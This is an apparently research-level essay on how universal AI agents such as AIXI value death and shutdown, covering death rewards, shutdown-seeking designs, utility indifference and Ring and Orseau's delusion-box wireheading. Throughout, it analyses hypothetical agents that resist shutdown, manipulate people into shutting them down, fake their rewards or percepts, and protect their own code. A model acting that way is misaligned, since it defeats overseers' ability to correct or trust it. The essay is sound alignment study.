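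The problem occurs in practice in imitation learning, where a program infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations and uses it to train an agent. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks, cites Kostrikov and colleagues' finding that many implementations wrongly give final states a value of 0. Two of the tasks test for this. In both, the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes will do well when the rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1, so a good score on only one of the tasks may reflect the bias rather than learning.

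Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the two tendencies survival bias and termination bias. In the method they study, a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D̂ that an action came from the expert, and this estimate determines the reward. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D̂), is always positive, and another, log D̂, is always negative.

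Positive rewards can be a problem even with a perfect discriminator. To show this, they imagine a discriminator that gives R for each expert action and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and collect a last R, or it can alternate forever between a wasted step and an expert action, which is worth γR/(1 − γ²). The second option is at least as good once γ reaches about 0.618, and at γ = 0.9 it is worth nearly five times as much.

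Their experiments used five small grid tasks, with results averaged over three random seeds. Agents with the positive reward tended to stay alive and leave the task undone. With the negative reward, agents learned the simpler tasks even when the researchers fixed the discriminator's estimate at 0.5, which made the reward −0.69 for every action and removed all information about the expert. They succeeded because reaching the goal was the only way to end those tasks. In tasks with other exits, such as lava or a door of the wrong colour, agents trained with the negative reward settled on inferior policies. Jena and colleagues propose a reward that can take either sign, log D̂ − log(1 − D̂), so that it rewards expert moves and penalises aimless ones.

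These are trained networks in toy settings, and they have little in common with AIXI except the rule that no rewards come after the end. That rule seems to be enough to make an agent avoid death in some cases and seek it in others.

### Choosing the death reward

A designer might prefer to set the value of death deliberately rather than let it depend on an arbitrary reward range. The direct way, which Martin and colleagues mention, is to add an explicit death-state with a reward rᵈ. Adding the same constant to every reward, including rᵈ, then does not change the agent's behaviour.

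A death reward can also be set indirectly, without a death-state, by shifting the other rewards. A policy's value with a death reward of rᵈ is V + rᵈ × D. If we leave death at 0 and subtract rᵈ from every other reward, the value is V − rᵈ × (1 − D). This is lower by rᵈ for every policy, so the agent makes the same choices under either set of rewards. Anyone who picks a reward range for a universal agent therefore also picks a death reward, knowingly or not. Martin and colleagues describe the range as a parameter for the agent's drive to preserve itself.

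The parameter rᵈ is crude, however, because it is a single number, while the value of staying alive changes from one situation to the next. With rᵈ = 0.3, the agent accepts death whenever its best prospects are worth less than 0.3 and resists it whenever they are worth more. To make the agent neutral about being switched off, a designer would have to set rᵈ to exactly the value of its best prospects, which would have changed by the next step.

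Using a single number for the final state also means that every ending gets the same reward. Jena and colleagues raise this objection to a method by Kostrikov and colleagues, which learns a reward for the final state instead of leaving it at 0. In one of the grid tasks, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. An agent that gets most of its reward for ending the episode has little reason to choose the red door.

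Allowing negative rewards also has a theoretical drawback. Wyeth and Hutter point out that a program can then generally no longer approach the value of a policy from below.

### An agent built to end itself

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a kind of tripwire. In AI safety, a tripwire is a mechanism that shuts a system down if it violates some condition, for instance by showing a dangerous ability. Someone has to specify the condition, and a sufficiently intelligent system may find a way around it. An agent with negative rewards needs no such condition. While it knows of no way to affect when it dies, shifting its rewards to be negative doesn't change its behavior, and it works at its task to keep its losses small. Once it is competent enough to destroy itself, it has a reason to do that "instead of recursively self-improving toward superintelligence". It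 also has no motive to get around the mechanism, since the mechanism is its own preference for death.

The proposal is tentative. According to the paper, a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and giving it a reasonably safe means of self-destruction is a significant design challenge. Theorem 8 doesn't help with these problems, because it applies when a certain and immediate death is available and doesn't cover what the agent does to get into that position.

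We can estimate how much punishment the agent would accept in order to die. Let rewards lie between −1 and 0, let γ be 0.99, and suppose that ordinary life gives a reward of −0.5 per step. Spending n steps at a reward of −1 and then dying has a normalized discounted value of −(1 − γⁿ), which is greater than the −0.5 from ordinary life when n is at most 68. The agent would therefore choose a death that took up to 68 steps to reach, even if the designers gave each of those steps the lowest possible reward. Harm to others affects this choice only if it lowers the rewards, and it cannot lower them below −1 per step.

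The tripwire may also fire at the wrong time. It fires when the agent becomes able to end itself, which may have little to do with how dangerous the agent is. A robot with negative rewards might destroy itself by driving down the first staircase it sees, long before it is dangerous or useful. If the designers remove such easy ways to die so that the robot does some work, the remaining ways require more power.

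### Shutdown as the only goal

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) bases a design on that last problem. It proposes AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, placed in an "unfriendly environment" that keeps the goal out of reach until the system develops a dangerous ability. For example, designers worried about hacking could put the shutdown button in a safe that opens to anyone who can crack its cryptographic codes, and offer the system access to the safe in return for completed tasks. As long as the system cannot hack, its quickest way to shutdown is to do the tasks. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, so the designers learn of the ability without anyone getting hurt.

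In the universal theory, this is an agent that receives only a reward of −1 at every step. Its value is −(1 − D), so it can raise its value only by dying sooner. Goldstein and Robinson cite Martin and colleagues when discussing a way their own training method may fail. A system rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may learn to pursue pressing the button instead of shutting down, so it may disconnect the button and press it repeatedly. Negative rewards might tie the goal more closely to shutdown, since pressing a disconnected button would not stop them.

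Shutdown is appealing as a goal partly because the agent cannot overdo it. An agent that has to make a thousand paperclips can never be quite sure that it succeeded, so it may keep counting them or making spares, using ever more resources. An agent that has shut down does nothing further. An agent is also unlikely to believe wrongly that it has shut down, because if it has any beliefs, it is evidently still running.

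*Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky, raises the main objection to agents that seek shutdown, which is that they have a motive to manipulate people into shutting them down. Goldstein and Robinson distinguish two worries. The manipulation might do harm, or it might work so well that the system is never on long enough to be useful. They reply that either outcome would show that the designers had built the environment badly, and that the designers could correct it in the next version. For example, if a system that should be drawing cute animals draws disturbing ones to get itself switched off, the designers might give its successor a slow shutdown that first cuts its computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone. Misbehaving would then be a worse way to reach shutdown than doing the work.

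This answer is fair for disturbing pictures but less convincing for serious harm, because it assumes that the designers can try again after a failure. People usually respond to dangerous behaviour by switching the system off, which is this system's goal. The worse it behaves, the faster they will switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that a decisive objection would have to show that no effective unfriendly environment is possible. But anyone who wants to run such a system needs positive grounds for thinking that a particular environment will work, and those become harder to find as the system gets better at discovering shortcuts.

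They acknowledge further dangers, mostly in footnotes. A system that expects only one chance to shut down might first try to disempower humanity so that nobody could interfere, although they think that simply making a reasonable attempt would be more reliable. A system with access to a bomb might destroy many people along with itself. If it regarded all its copies as itself, it might try to destroy the whole world to make sure none was left running. It might also resist any attempt to replace its goal, since without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. As a fallback, they discuss using shutdown-seeking systems only to test the development process and giving deployed systems other goals. This avoids the manipulation of users but leaves the deployed systems without a tripwire.

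### Making the agent indifferent

*Corrigibility* takes a different approach, utility indifference, which builds on earlier work by Stuart Armstrong. As Goldstein and Robinson describe it, the agent has two utility functions, an ordinary one for its task and another that assigns utility to being shut down, and a button determines which of them applies. If the agent expects more utility from the first, it has a reason to keep the button from being pressed, and if it expects more from the second, it has a reason to get someone to press it. The proposal weights the two functions so that, until someone presses the button, the agent always expects the same utility either way and gains nothing by influencing the decision.

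In terms of rewards, this replaces the fixed rᵈ with a reward that always equals the value of carrying on. If carrying on is worth 0.7 at some point in the history, so is shutdown, and if that value drops to 0.2, so does the compensation. This removes the objection to a single number, but the compensation has to be exact. If it is 0.69 or 0.71 when carrying on is worth 0.7, the agent has a small reason to resist or to seek shutdown, and Thornley's results suggest that a patient agent would give up something to act on it. Goldstein and Robinson think that getting the balance right in a trained system would be considerably harder than rewarding shutdown. They also note that indifference shares a weakness with their own proposal, since either kind of agent may build helper agents for parts of its task, and the helpers may not have the same attitude to shutdown.

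Compensating the agent for death also removes its reason to avoid risk. In the risk calculation, the agent refused risks because dying would deprive it of a future worth b. If every death brings compensation worth b, the agent loses nothing by dying, so it will accept any risk short of certain death for any gain. For example, it would drive along the edge of a cliff to save a second. To keep it careful, the designers would have to give the compensation when the button is pressed and withhold it when the agent falls, but a missing percept looks the same in both cases.

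## Does missing probability have to mean death?

AIXI's switch from avoiding death to seeking it depends on interpreting missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. This interpretation fits the perilous environment, where the interaction can end. But AIXI plans with the mixture ξ rather than the true environment, and ξ has missing probability because some of the programs in it halt or loop forever. Wyeth and Hutter write in *Value Under Ignorance* that they know of no strong argument that this missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. They propose interpreting it instead as ignorance about what comes next, which the agent values at the worst that could follow. Adding a constant to every reward then doesn't change what the agent does.

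### Programs that stop predicting

Suppose a program in the mixture reproduces every percept for a thousand steps and then prints nothing more. Wyeth and Hutter consider two ways to interpret this. If we take the program literally, it describes a world in which the interaction ends after step 1,000. We can also treat it as a forecasting tool that worked for a thousand steps and then broke, in which case the missing output is no evidence about step 1,001. On this second view, the mixture is a practical way to pool many forecasts, and we can use it without believing that any of the programs is true.

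Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, also doubts the literal view. The theory uses semimeasures because those that a computer can approximate from below include a universal one, and Sterkenburg regards them as "primarily a formal necessity". If any prediction problem can be written as a sequence of bits, as the theory's supporters hold, then some pattern of bits could represent the end of the universe, and the missing probability would not be needed for that purpose. The death-percept of Martin and colleagues works in much the same way. An agent could assign its chance of dying to that percept, but some programs in its mixture would still stop producing output, and the probability still missing would need another explanation. Sterkenburg does allow for a literal reading in which a machine with random input generates the data and may at some point stop, but this changes the original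 problem, in which there is always a next bit.

The size of the gap also gives little support for interpreting it as death. For strings of bits, the lower bound on the missing share, c × 2^(−K(n)), is much higher at n = 1,048,576 than at most numbers of similar size, because 1,048,576 can be described very briefly as 2^20. Part of the gap therefore depends on how briefly the step number can be described, which has nothing to do with danger.

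A theorem in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) shows a larger mismatch. It concerns sequences in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything. The normalised mixture's probability for the correct even bit approaches 1, but for some of these sequences the unnormalised mixture's does not. The two probabilities differ only by the factor 1 − L, where L is the semimeasure loss, so in those sequences L can't be approaching 0 at the even bits. If L were a chance of death, the unnormalised mixture would infinitely often assign at least some fixed positive probability to an imminent end, even though the sequence never ends and the even bits follow a simple rule.

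The death reading can also fail because AIXI could expect a robot's destruction without any missing probability. If a falling rock crushes the robot, the programs that model the rock may go on printing percepts, such as a black image and a reward of 0 at every step.

### A set of distributions instead of one

On Wyeth and Hutter's alternative reading, a semimeasure ν gives only a lower bound on the probability of each event. If A is a set of infinite histories, ν(A) is the sum of two parts:

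1. the probability of the infinite histories in A;
2. the probability missing after each finite history whose continuations all belong to A.

Missing probability therefore counts towards an event only if the event will happen however the history continues. The core of ν is the set of all probability measures p over infinite histories such that p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A. Each measure in the core distributes the probability missing after a finite history over that history's continuations.

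A source might have a one-half chance of never producing a bit and a one-half chance of producing fair coin flips forever. Its core contains every equal mixture of the fair-coin distribution and any distribution, so the probability that the first bit is 1 can be anywhere from ¼ to ¾.

Sets of distributions like this one are the subject of imprecise probability theory. Its advocates recommend them when an agent's list of possible environments may not include the true one, since the agent then has no good basis for choosing exact probabilities.

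### The Choquet integral

An agent with a set of distributions has no single expected value to maximise. The Choquet integral supplies one. For a quantity f that depends on the history, and a semimeasure whose total is 1, it is

∮ f dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db + ∫₋∞^0 [ν(f ≥ b) − 1] db.

The first part adds up thin layers of value, weighting the layer at each height b by the probability, under ν, that f is at least b. The second part matters only if f can be negative. If ν is an ordinary probability measure, the result is the ordinary expected value.

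Suppose the coin source gives a reward of 3 if the first bit is 1 and 1 if it is 0. Every continuation gives at least 1, so the layers from 0 to 1 count in full and contribute 1. The layers from 1 to 3 count only if the first bit is 1, which has a guaranteed probability of ¼, so they contribute 2 × ¼ = ½. The Choquet integral is therefore 1.5.

We get the same figure by searching the core for the worst distribution. It gives all the missing probability to a first bit of 0, so 1 has probability ¼ and 0 has probability ¾, and the expected payment is ¾ + ¾ = 1.5. The best distribution would give 2.5. The agreement holds generally for semimeasures of this kind:

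∮ f dν = the lowest expected value of f under any p in the core of ν.

*Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on decision theory, treats this as a standard fact about convex set functions, for which ν(A or B) + ν(A and B) is at least ν(A) + ν(B). An agent that maximises the Choquet integral therefore follows a max-min rule. It finds the worst distribution for each policy and chooses the policy whose worst case is best.

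### When the worst case has the same value as death

The death reading and the Choquet reading give the same value under the usual conventions. Wyeth and Hutter show this in two steps. The first uses an ordinary probability measure P that counts finite histories as possible outcomes, so the interaction can end. Lemma 12 states that the Choquet integral of a non-negative function f equals its expected value under P if we assign each finite history the value of its worst infinite continuation.

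The lemma follows almost directly from the definition of ν(A). Let A be the event that f ≥ b. The missing probability after a finite history counts towards A only if every continuation has f ≥ b, that is, only if the worst one does. So ν(f ≥ b) equals the probability under P that the extended f is at least b. Integrating both sides over b gives the two integrals in the lemma.

Theorem 11 applies the lemma to discounted reward. If the set of possible rewards is finite, contains no negative numbers and includes 0, the worst continuation of a finite history gives a reward of 0 at every later step. The history is therefore worth only the rewards already received. The recursive value function assigns the same value to a life that ends there, so the Choquet integral equals the standard value.

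An agent with rewards from 0 to 1 will therefore make the same choices whether its missing probability means death or ignorance. Under the death reading, that probability contributes 0 because a dead agent receives no more rewards, while under the Choquet reading it contributes 0 because that is the lowest reward the agent could still receive.

### The perilous environment under three readings

The two readings give different values if 0 is not a possible reward. In the perilous environment, action 1 safely gives 1, and action 2 gives 2 but ends the interaction half the time, so the only rewards are 1 and 2. Wyeth and Hutter calculate the values under the death reading and note that the Choquet integral for action 2 is higher. They don't calculate that integral or the value under normalisation, but both follow from the definitions.

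If the agent always chooses action 2, it earns ⅔ from the steps before the gap. The steps after the gap also make up ⅔ of the discounted future. The worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at each of those steps, so the Choquet value is ⅔ + ⅔ × 1 = 4/3. With normalisation, the agent expects a reward of 2 at every step, so the value is 2. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1 under all three readings, because it involves no missing probability.

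| Reading of the gap | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Always action 1, with 3 subtracted from each reward | Always action 2, with 3 subtracted from each reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

With the original rewards, the agent chooses action 1 under the death reading and action 2 under the other two. The pessimistic agent takes more risk here because the lowest reward it considers possible is 1, which the safe action also gives.

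The worst case also breaks a rule of this environment. Action 2 always gives 2 when it gives anything, but the core includes distributions in which, after the gap, the agent keeps choosing action 2 and receives 1 each time. If we allowed only continuations that follow the rule, an agent that kept to action 2 would always receive 2, and the Choquet value would be 2, the same as under normalisation.

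None of this shows which reading is correct, because that depends on what causes the gap. Wyeth and Hutter specify that the interaction in the perilous environment terminates, so an agent that always chooses action 2 will collect ⅔ on average, whatever it expected. If the gap came only from programs that had stopped predicting, while the real environment kept giving a reward of 2, an agent using the death reading would miss half the available reward.

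### Why a constant no longer matters

The last two columns of the table show the effect of subtracting 3 from every reward. Under the death reading, the agent switches to the action that may kill it. Under the other readings, both values fall by 3 and the agent's preference stays the same.

For the Choquet integral, this holds in every environment. If the discount weights add up to 1, adding a constant c to every reward raises the discounted total of every infinite history by c. The expected value under each distribution in the core then rises by c, and so does the lowest of these expected values. *A note on the Choquet type operators* (2020) calls this property of the integral translation invariance.

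The formulas for death rewards give the same result. Under the death reading, adding c raises a policy's value by c × (1 − D), where D is the discounted share of the future that lies after the gap. Under the Choquet reading, the lowest possible reward also rises by c, which adds c × D for the steps after the gap, so every policy's value rises by c in total.

So Theorem 8, in which an agent with negative rewards seeks certain death, has no counterpart under the Choquet reading. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 0 and ordinary life gives −0.5 per step. Under the death reading, an action certain to end the interaction is worth 0, so the agent takes it. But under the Choquet reading, the action is worth −1, the value of the worst possible future, so the agent avoids it. Changing the reward values could not make the action attractive, because no policy can be worth less than receiving the lowest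 reward at every step. The agent could at most be indifferent, and only if all its alternatives were equally bad. A negative reward range would therefore not work as a tripwire for such an agent. Its designers would have to add an explicit death-state with a higher reward than ordinary life.

The Choquet reading in effect sets the death reward equal to the lowest reward on the list. Designers can therefore put the zero of the reward scale wherever they like, but they have to be careful about its lower end, because even a reward that never occurs can change what the agent does. If they add 0 to the list for the perilous environment, which never gives that reward, always choosing action 2 is worth ⅔ again, and the agent goes back to action 1. If they also add −10, the value of always choosing action 2 falls to ⅔ − ⅔ × 10 = −6. Under the death reading, adding a reward that never occurs makes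 no difference.

### What a computer can approach from below

The Choquet reading also has an advantage in computability. Wyeth and Hutter's Theorem 16 covers agents that maximise a non-negative, continuous utility function of the infinite history. Continuity means roughly that events in the distant future make very little difference to the utility. If programs can approach the utility and the environment's probabilities from below, then a program can also approach the Choquet value of the best policy from below.

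Continuity ensures that a best policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first takes action 1. Without discounting, the agent should take action 1 at some point, but it would always gain by waiting one more step, so there is no best policy.

The computability result fails under the death reading when rewards can be negative. Suppose that the next reward is 0 with probability 0.3 and −1 with probability 0.5, while the remaining 0.2 is missing. A program that runs the underlying computations might at first have found only 0.2 of the probability for 0 and 0.3 for −1. If it counts only what it has found, its estimate of the expected reward starts at −0.3 and falls to −0.5 as it finds the rest, so the first estimate was not a lower bound. Under the Choquet reading, the program assigns a reward of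 −1 to all the probability it has not yet found. Its estimate then starts at −0.8 and rises to −0.7, and the program would never have to lower it.

Under the death reading, a designer could in principle assign any utility to a history that ends in death, but by Lemma 12 a Choquet integral always assigns it the utility of its worst continuation. The most general utilities under the death reading are therefore not Choquet integrals. A program also can't always approach the resulting values from below, because the probability that the interaction ends after a particular history is the probability of reaching that history minus the probability of continuing past it. A program can approach both of those probabilities from below, but its estimate of their difference may rise or fall along the way.

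The practical gain is small. Leike and Hutter already had a limit-computable agent that comes within any chosen margin of the best policy, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that the new theorem doesn't directly improve on it. The theorem can help prove that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time, converges, though this also depends on the strength of the proof system. Learning complicates matters because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of what the agent has seen, and the quotient of two rising estimates can fall. The agent can avoid the division by maximising the integral over the histories that match its experience so far, since dividing by the same positive number would not change how the policies rank.

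### Is it reasonable to assume the worst?

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that their reading does not by itself justify pessimism. The core is the set of distributions compatible with what the agent knows, and an agent could plan for the worst of them, the best, or something in between. In the perilous environment with 0 on the list of rewards, always choosing action 2 is worth ⅔ in the worst case and 2 in the best. An agent that took a weighted average of the two would choose the safe action only if the worst case had more than three quarters of the weight.

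One argument for the max-min rule is that it guarantees the agent an expected reward of at least the Choquet value if the true distribution belongs to the core. But every distribution in the core describes a history that never ends, so the guarantee does not cover a real ending. With only 1 and 2 as possible rewards, the guaranteed minimum for always choosing action 2 is 4/3, but the agent's expected reward is 2/3 if the history can really end. Including 0 among the possible rewards fixes this, because an endless run of zeros is worth the same as stopping.

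An agent that can't predict its future can't steer it towards reward, so it has reason to expect less than it could achieve with a good forecast. But without steering, the outcome is more likely to be mediocre than the worst possible. In announcing the paper *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the work as one line of evidence that pessimism might be a natural response to ignorance, and adds that the implications for rationality need further study.

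### Ignoring the gap

Normalisation avoids both death and pessimism. The normalised mixture is a measure, so adding a constant to every reward does not change the agent's choices. The theorem about the even bits also supports normalisation, because the normalised mixture learns a pattern there that the original can miss. Lattimore and colleagues call this form of normalisation the most attractive, both philosophically and technically, but add that it is not the only one.

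Different ways of redistributing the missing probability can produce considerably different predictions. Suppose the mixture contains two equally weighted programs, and the next percept is either X or Y. The first program gives X a probability of 0.8 and Y 0.2. The second gives X 0 and Y 0.1, leaving 0.9 missing. The mixture gives X 0.4 and Y 0.15, which normalisation rescales to about 0.73 and 0.27. If we instead normalise each program before mixing, the second program gives Y a probability of 1, and the mixture gives X 0.4 and Y 0.6. The agent would consider X more likely under the first rule and Y more likely under the second. Wyeth and Hutter know of no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability, and they leave the search for a philosophically justified one to future work.

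Before the agent starts, we could also remove every program that will ever fall silent. Leike and Hutter show that the resulting mixture is not even limit-computable. The ordinary normalised mixture is limit-computable, but no program can approximate it from below. Sterkenburg asks why anyone who gives up approximation from below should keep the semimeasures at all, when they could start from a mixture of all limit-computable measures.

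Normalisation has a more serious weakness as a decision rule. If a danger appears in the agent's model only as missing probability, normalisation removes it from the model, and the agent will take the risk for any gain in reward. Under the Choquet rule, the agent remains somewhat cautious as long as the list of rewards includes one lower than the reward it can safely earn.

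## Why would an agent that controls its own inputs care only about survival?

So far, the environment has decided which rewards the agent receives. Ring and Orseau consider an agent that can set its own reward. They argue that it will set the reward to the maximum and keep it there. Its reward can then fall only if it loses this ability, so if the environment can overwrite the agent's code, the agent will behave as if its only task were to survive. Ring and Orseau support their claims with arguments rather than proofs, and the step from controlling reward to seeking only survival depends on several strong assumptions.

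### The delusion box

A delusion box is any mechanism that lets the agent rewrite its percepts before it receives them. Ring and Orseau model it by splitting the environment into an inner environment, which is the ordinary world containing the agent's task, and the box, which stands between the inner environment and the agent. Each action consists of an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program d for the box. When the inner environment produces a percept oᵉ, the box runs d on it, and the agent receives d(oᵉ).

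At first, d passes every percept on unchanged. The agent could instead send a program that leaves the camera image alone and changes the reward to 1, the highest possible. The inner environment has no access to the program the box is running. The two parts of the action are separate, so the agent can fake a reward and still use its ordinary action for something else.

The agent doesn't know in advance that there is a box or that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume it has already explored enough to assign the box the probability their argument requires.

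In a real machine, the equivalent of the box might be the hardware that delivers the reward, which a capable agent could reprogram. AI researchers call this wireheading. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of universal agents, includes a grid world with one tile that lets an agent that steps on it replace all its rewards with the largest integer JavaScript handles safely, about 10¹⁶. No policy that leaves the rewards unaltered can earn nearly as much in that world, so the demonstration illustrates the argument but doesn't test it.

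### When is the box worth trying?

Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to there being a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Measure value as average reward per step, so that the maximum is 1. Ring and Orseau's argument for Statement 1 compares two bounds:

1. If the agent tries the box, it gets 1 at every step if the box exists. Its value is therefore at least P, even if it gets nothing when there is no box.
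2. If it doesn't try the box, it gets r̄ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. Its value is therefore at most P × r̄ + (1 − P).

The first is larger than the second when P × (2 − r̄) > 1, so the agent will use the box at the latest when

P > 1/(2 − r̄).

The threshold is 2/3 for r̄ = 0.5. It falls to 1/2 if honest behaviour earns nothing and rises to about 0.91 if it earns 0.9, because an agent that is already doing well has less to gain.

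An actual agent would probably try the box at a much lower P, because both bounds rest on assumptions that make trying it look worse. These are that an agent looking for a box that isn't there loses all its reward, and that an honest agent in a world without a box gets the maximum. Suppose instead that the agent plans 100 steps ahead, that honest work earns 0.5 per step in either world, and that one step is enough to find out whether the box works. An agent whose attempt fails then loses one step's reward, which leaves an average of 0.495, while a successful attempt raises the average to 1. The attempt is worthwhile once P is above about 1%.

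Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine would use the box too. The Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its utility. The proof would be about the utility as defined, which the box does increase.

### Faking a goal or a prediction

Other kinds of utility can be exploited in the same way. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, which it can do only once, and the weight of that utility halves with each step of delay. But the agent uses only its percepts to judge whether it has reached the goal. If the real route takes 10 steps and a convincing series of fake percepts takes 4, the real route is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰ and the fake one at least P × 2⁻⁴. The agent therefore prefers the fake route once P is above 2⁻⁶, or 1/64. Statement 2 is the general claim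 that the agent will use the box if the fake route is sufficiently shorter than the real one.

A prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next percept. Each error rules out at least half of the remaining weight in its mixture, so if the true environment started with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the agent may make about 1,000 errors before it predicts that environment reliably. But many environments contain a delusion box, and their combined weight might be 2⁻²⁰, so the agent would need only about 20 errors to become convinced that it has a box. It can then have the box produce an endless string of zeros and predict each one correctly (Statement 3).

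When these two agents deceive themselves, they lose information about the world, because they have to replace the percepts that carry it. A reward-seeking agent needs to replace only its reward, a single number. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour with human drug use, but point out that it can still reason and observe the world. They also consider a knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility is what it learns about its environment, and argue that it has no lasting reason to use the box.

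### An agent that doesn't value its own code

So far, using the box has carried no risk for these agents, because nothing could harm them. To make them mortal, Ring and Orseau put the agents' code where the inner environment can overwrite it. The action now has a third part, the code that the agent proposes for its next step. The environment returns the code that will actually run, which may be different. The box can't disguise the returned code, because it rewrites only observations and rewards.

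*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), a companion paper, had considered a more limited case in which the environment can read the agent's code but not change it. The agent can then lose its code only by its own choice. The paper's "simpleton gambit" tests whether an agent would make that choice. The agent can get a higher reward than it could obtain any other way if it turns itself into a program that only ever performs some default action.

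According to LessWrong's reference entry *Simpleton Gambit*, a utility-maximising agent accepts the offer because no alternative has a higher utility. If the agent is wrong about the offer, it ends up with very little and can do nothing about it. Suppose that ordinary life is worth 0.5 per step, and that accepting brings 1 per step forever if the offer is genuine and 0 otherwise. The agent should then accept if it thinks the offer is more likely than not to be genuine.

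So a reward-seeking agent will give up its code, and with it all its intelligence, if it gets enough reward in return. It has a reason to protect the code only if losing the code would reduce its reward. The second paper sets up a world in which that happens.

### From maximum reward to survival

Statement 6 compares the survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its original code is intact and 0 otherwise, with a reward-seeking agent that has a delusion box. It assumes that only two programs can ever run, the agent's original code and a "simpleton" that always takes action 0, makes the box output 0, and proposes itself as the next program. It also assumes that the percept has room for both the faked reward and everything the inner environment sends.

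The argument takes three steps:

1. While the original code is running, the agent can set its reward to 1. An optimal agent does so at every step, since anything less would not be optimal.
2. If the original code is not running, the simpleton is, and the reward is 0.
3. The reward is therefore 1 when the original code is in place and 0 when it isn't, which is how the survival agent's utility works. The two agents also plan equally far ahead, so they make the same choices.

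The reward at a given step depends on the code that chose the action at that step, while the survival agent's utility depends on the code that the environment returns afterwards. The survival agent therefore looks one step further ahead. This means the two agents are not strictly identical, but the difference will rarely matter if both plan over many steps.

The assumption that the simpleton receives exactly 0 turns out to be unnecessary. Let the reward after replacement be some fixed number s. The reward-seeking agent's utility at each step is then

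s + (1 − s) × (the survival agent's utility).

In this model the percepts never stop, so adding a constant to rewards or multiplying them by a positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The equivalence therefore holds for any s below 1, as long as the reward drops at all. A rewired sensor in a real machine might stay rewired after the agent's program was gone, and then s would be 1. The agent could set the reward once and be indifferent to what happened to its code. Ring and Orseau's box works differently because it needs a new program at every step, and the simpleton always sends it the wrong one.

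The result would also change if s were not fixed. If the replacement program left the box alone, the true reward would come through. An agent that expected to lose its code eventually would then have some reason to leave its task in good order, because it would still count the rewards that arrived afterwards.

Allowing only one possible successor is a more serious restriction. If other programs could run, the agent might write one that sets the reward to 1 just as reliably and defends itself better. The reward-seeking agent would then propose that program as its replacement. The survival agent would refuse, since its utility falls to 0 if a single character of the original program changes. The reward-seeking agent protects its supply of reward, which amounts to protecting itself only if nothing else can keep the supply going.

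The agent also needs to observe the world accurately to protect itself. If faking the reward blocked out the rest of the percept, the agent could miss threats whenever it cheated, and the best policy might be to cheat only some of the time. For a reward-seeking agent, it is easy to accept that faking the reward leaves the rest of the percept intact, since the reward is a single number and can occupy a separate part of the percept.

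Statement 6 applies to an agent that already knows its true environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would behave similarly and, in the limit, identically, but they don't prove it, and there are reasons to doubt it. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that every deterministic policy keeps falling well short of the best possible value in some environment. A mortal agent may also have no second chance after a fatal mistake, and Ring and Orseau argue that a learning survival agent will stop exploring in some environments.

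In this model, the box is also invulnerable, like the device that runs the agent's code. If someone could unplug the box, the reward might fall below 1 while the code was still intact, so the agent would have to defend both the box and its code. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring drop the invulnerable device and define a measure of intelligence for an agent whose environment computes it, can modify it, and limits it in time and space.

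### Why no risk is acceptable at the maximum reward

By the earlier formula, a risky task is worthwhile only if it brings enough extra reward over staying safe to make up for the risk. An agent with a delusion box already gets the maximum reward while staying safe, so the task can't bring any extra. The agent will therefore refuse to take any risk, however small, to do its task.

Before it finds the box, the same agent may be willing to do the task. Suppose idling gives a reward of 0.5, while the task gives 1 but carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of death at each step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward about 10% higher than idling's is enough to justify that risk, so the agent does the task. Once it has the box, it won't, even though the task and its danger are the same.

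Nor does the agent have a reason to do work that is perfectly safe. Its ordinary actions can't raise its reward any further, but they can still make it less likely to lose its code. How much this is worth depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Ring and Orseau use a fixed planning horizon, but the calculation is simpler with geometric discounting. If the agent loses its code with probability p at each step, and the reward is 1 until then and 0 ever after, the value is (1 − γ)(1 − p)/(1 − γ(1 − p)), which gives:

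| Risk of losing the code at each step | Value if γ = 0.99 | Value if γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.999 | 0.91 |

The agent with the shorter horizon gains almost nothing by reducing the risk below 1 in 10,000. The agent with the longer horizon gains 0.41 by reducing it from there by another factor of ten, which is more than it could gain from most honest tasks.

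### Goals and predictions in a dangerous world

The case for survival is weaker for the other two agents. A mortal goal-seeking agent cannot observe the world while it uses the delusion box to fake success, and something may overwrite its code during that time. Ring and Orseau consider two outcomes likely. The agent may first look for a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box for as long as it needs. Or it may pursue the real goal, unless that is more dangerous than using the box.

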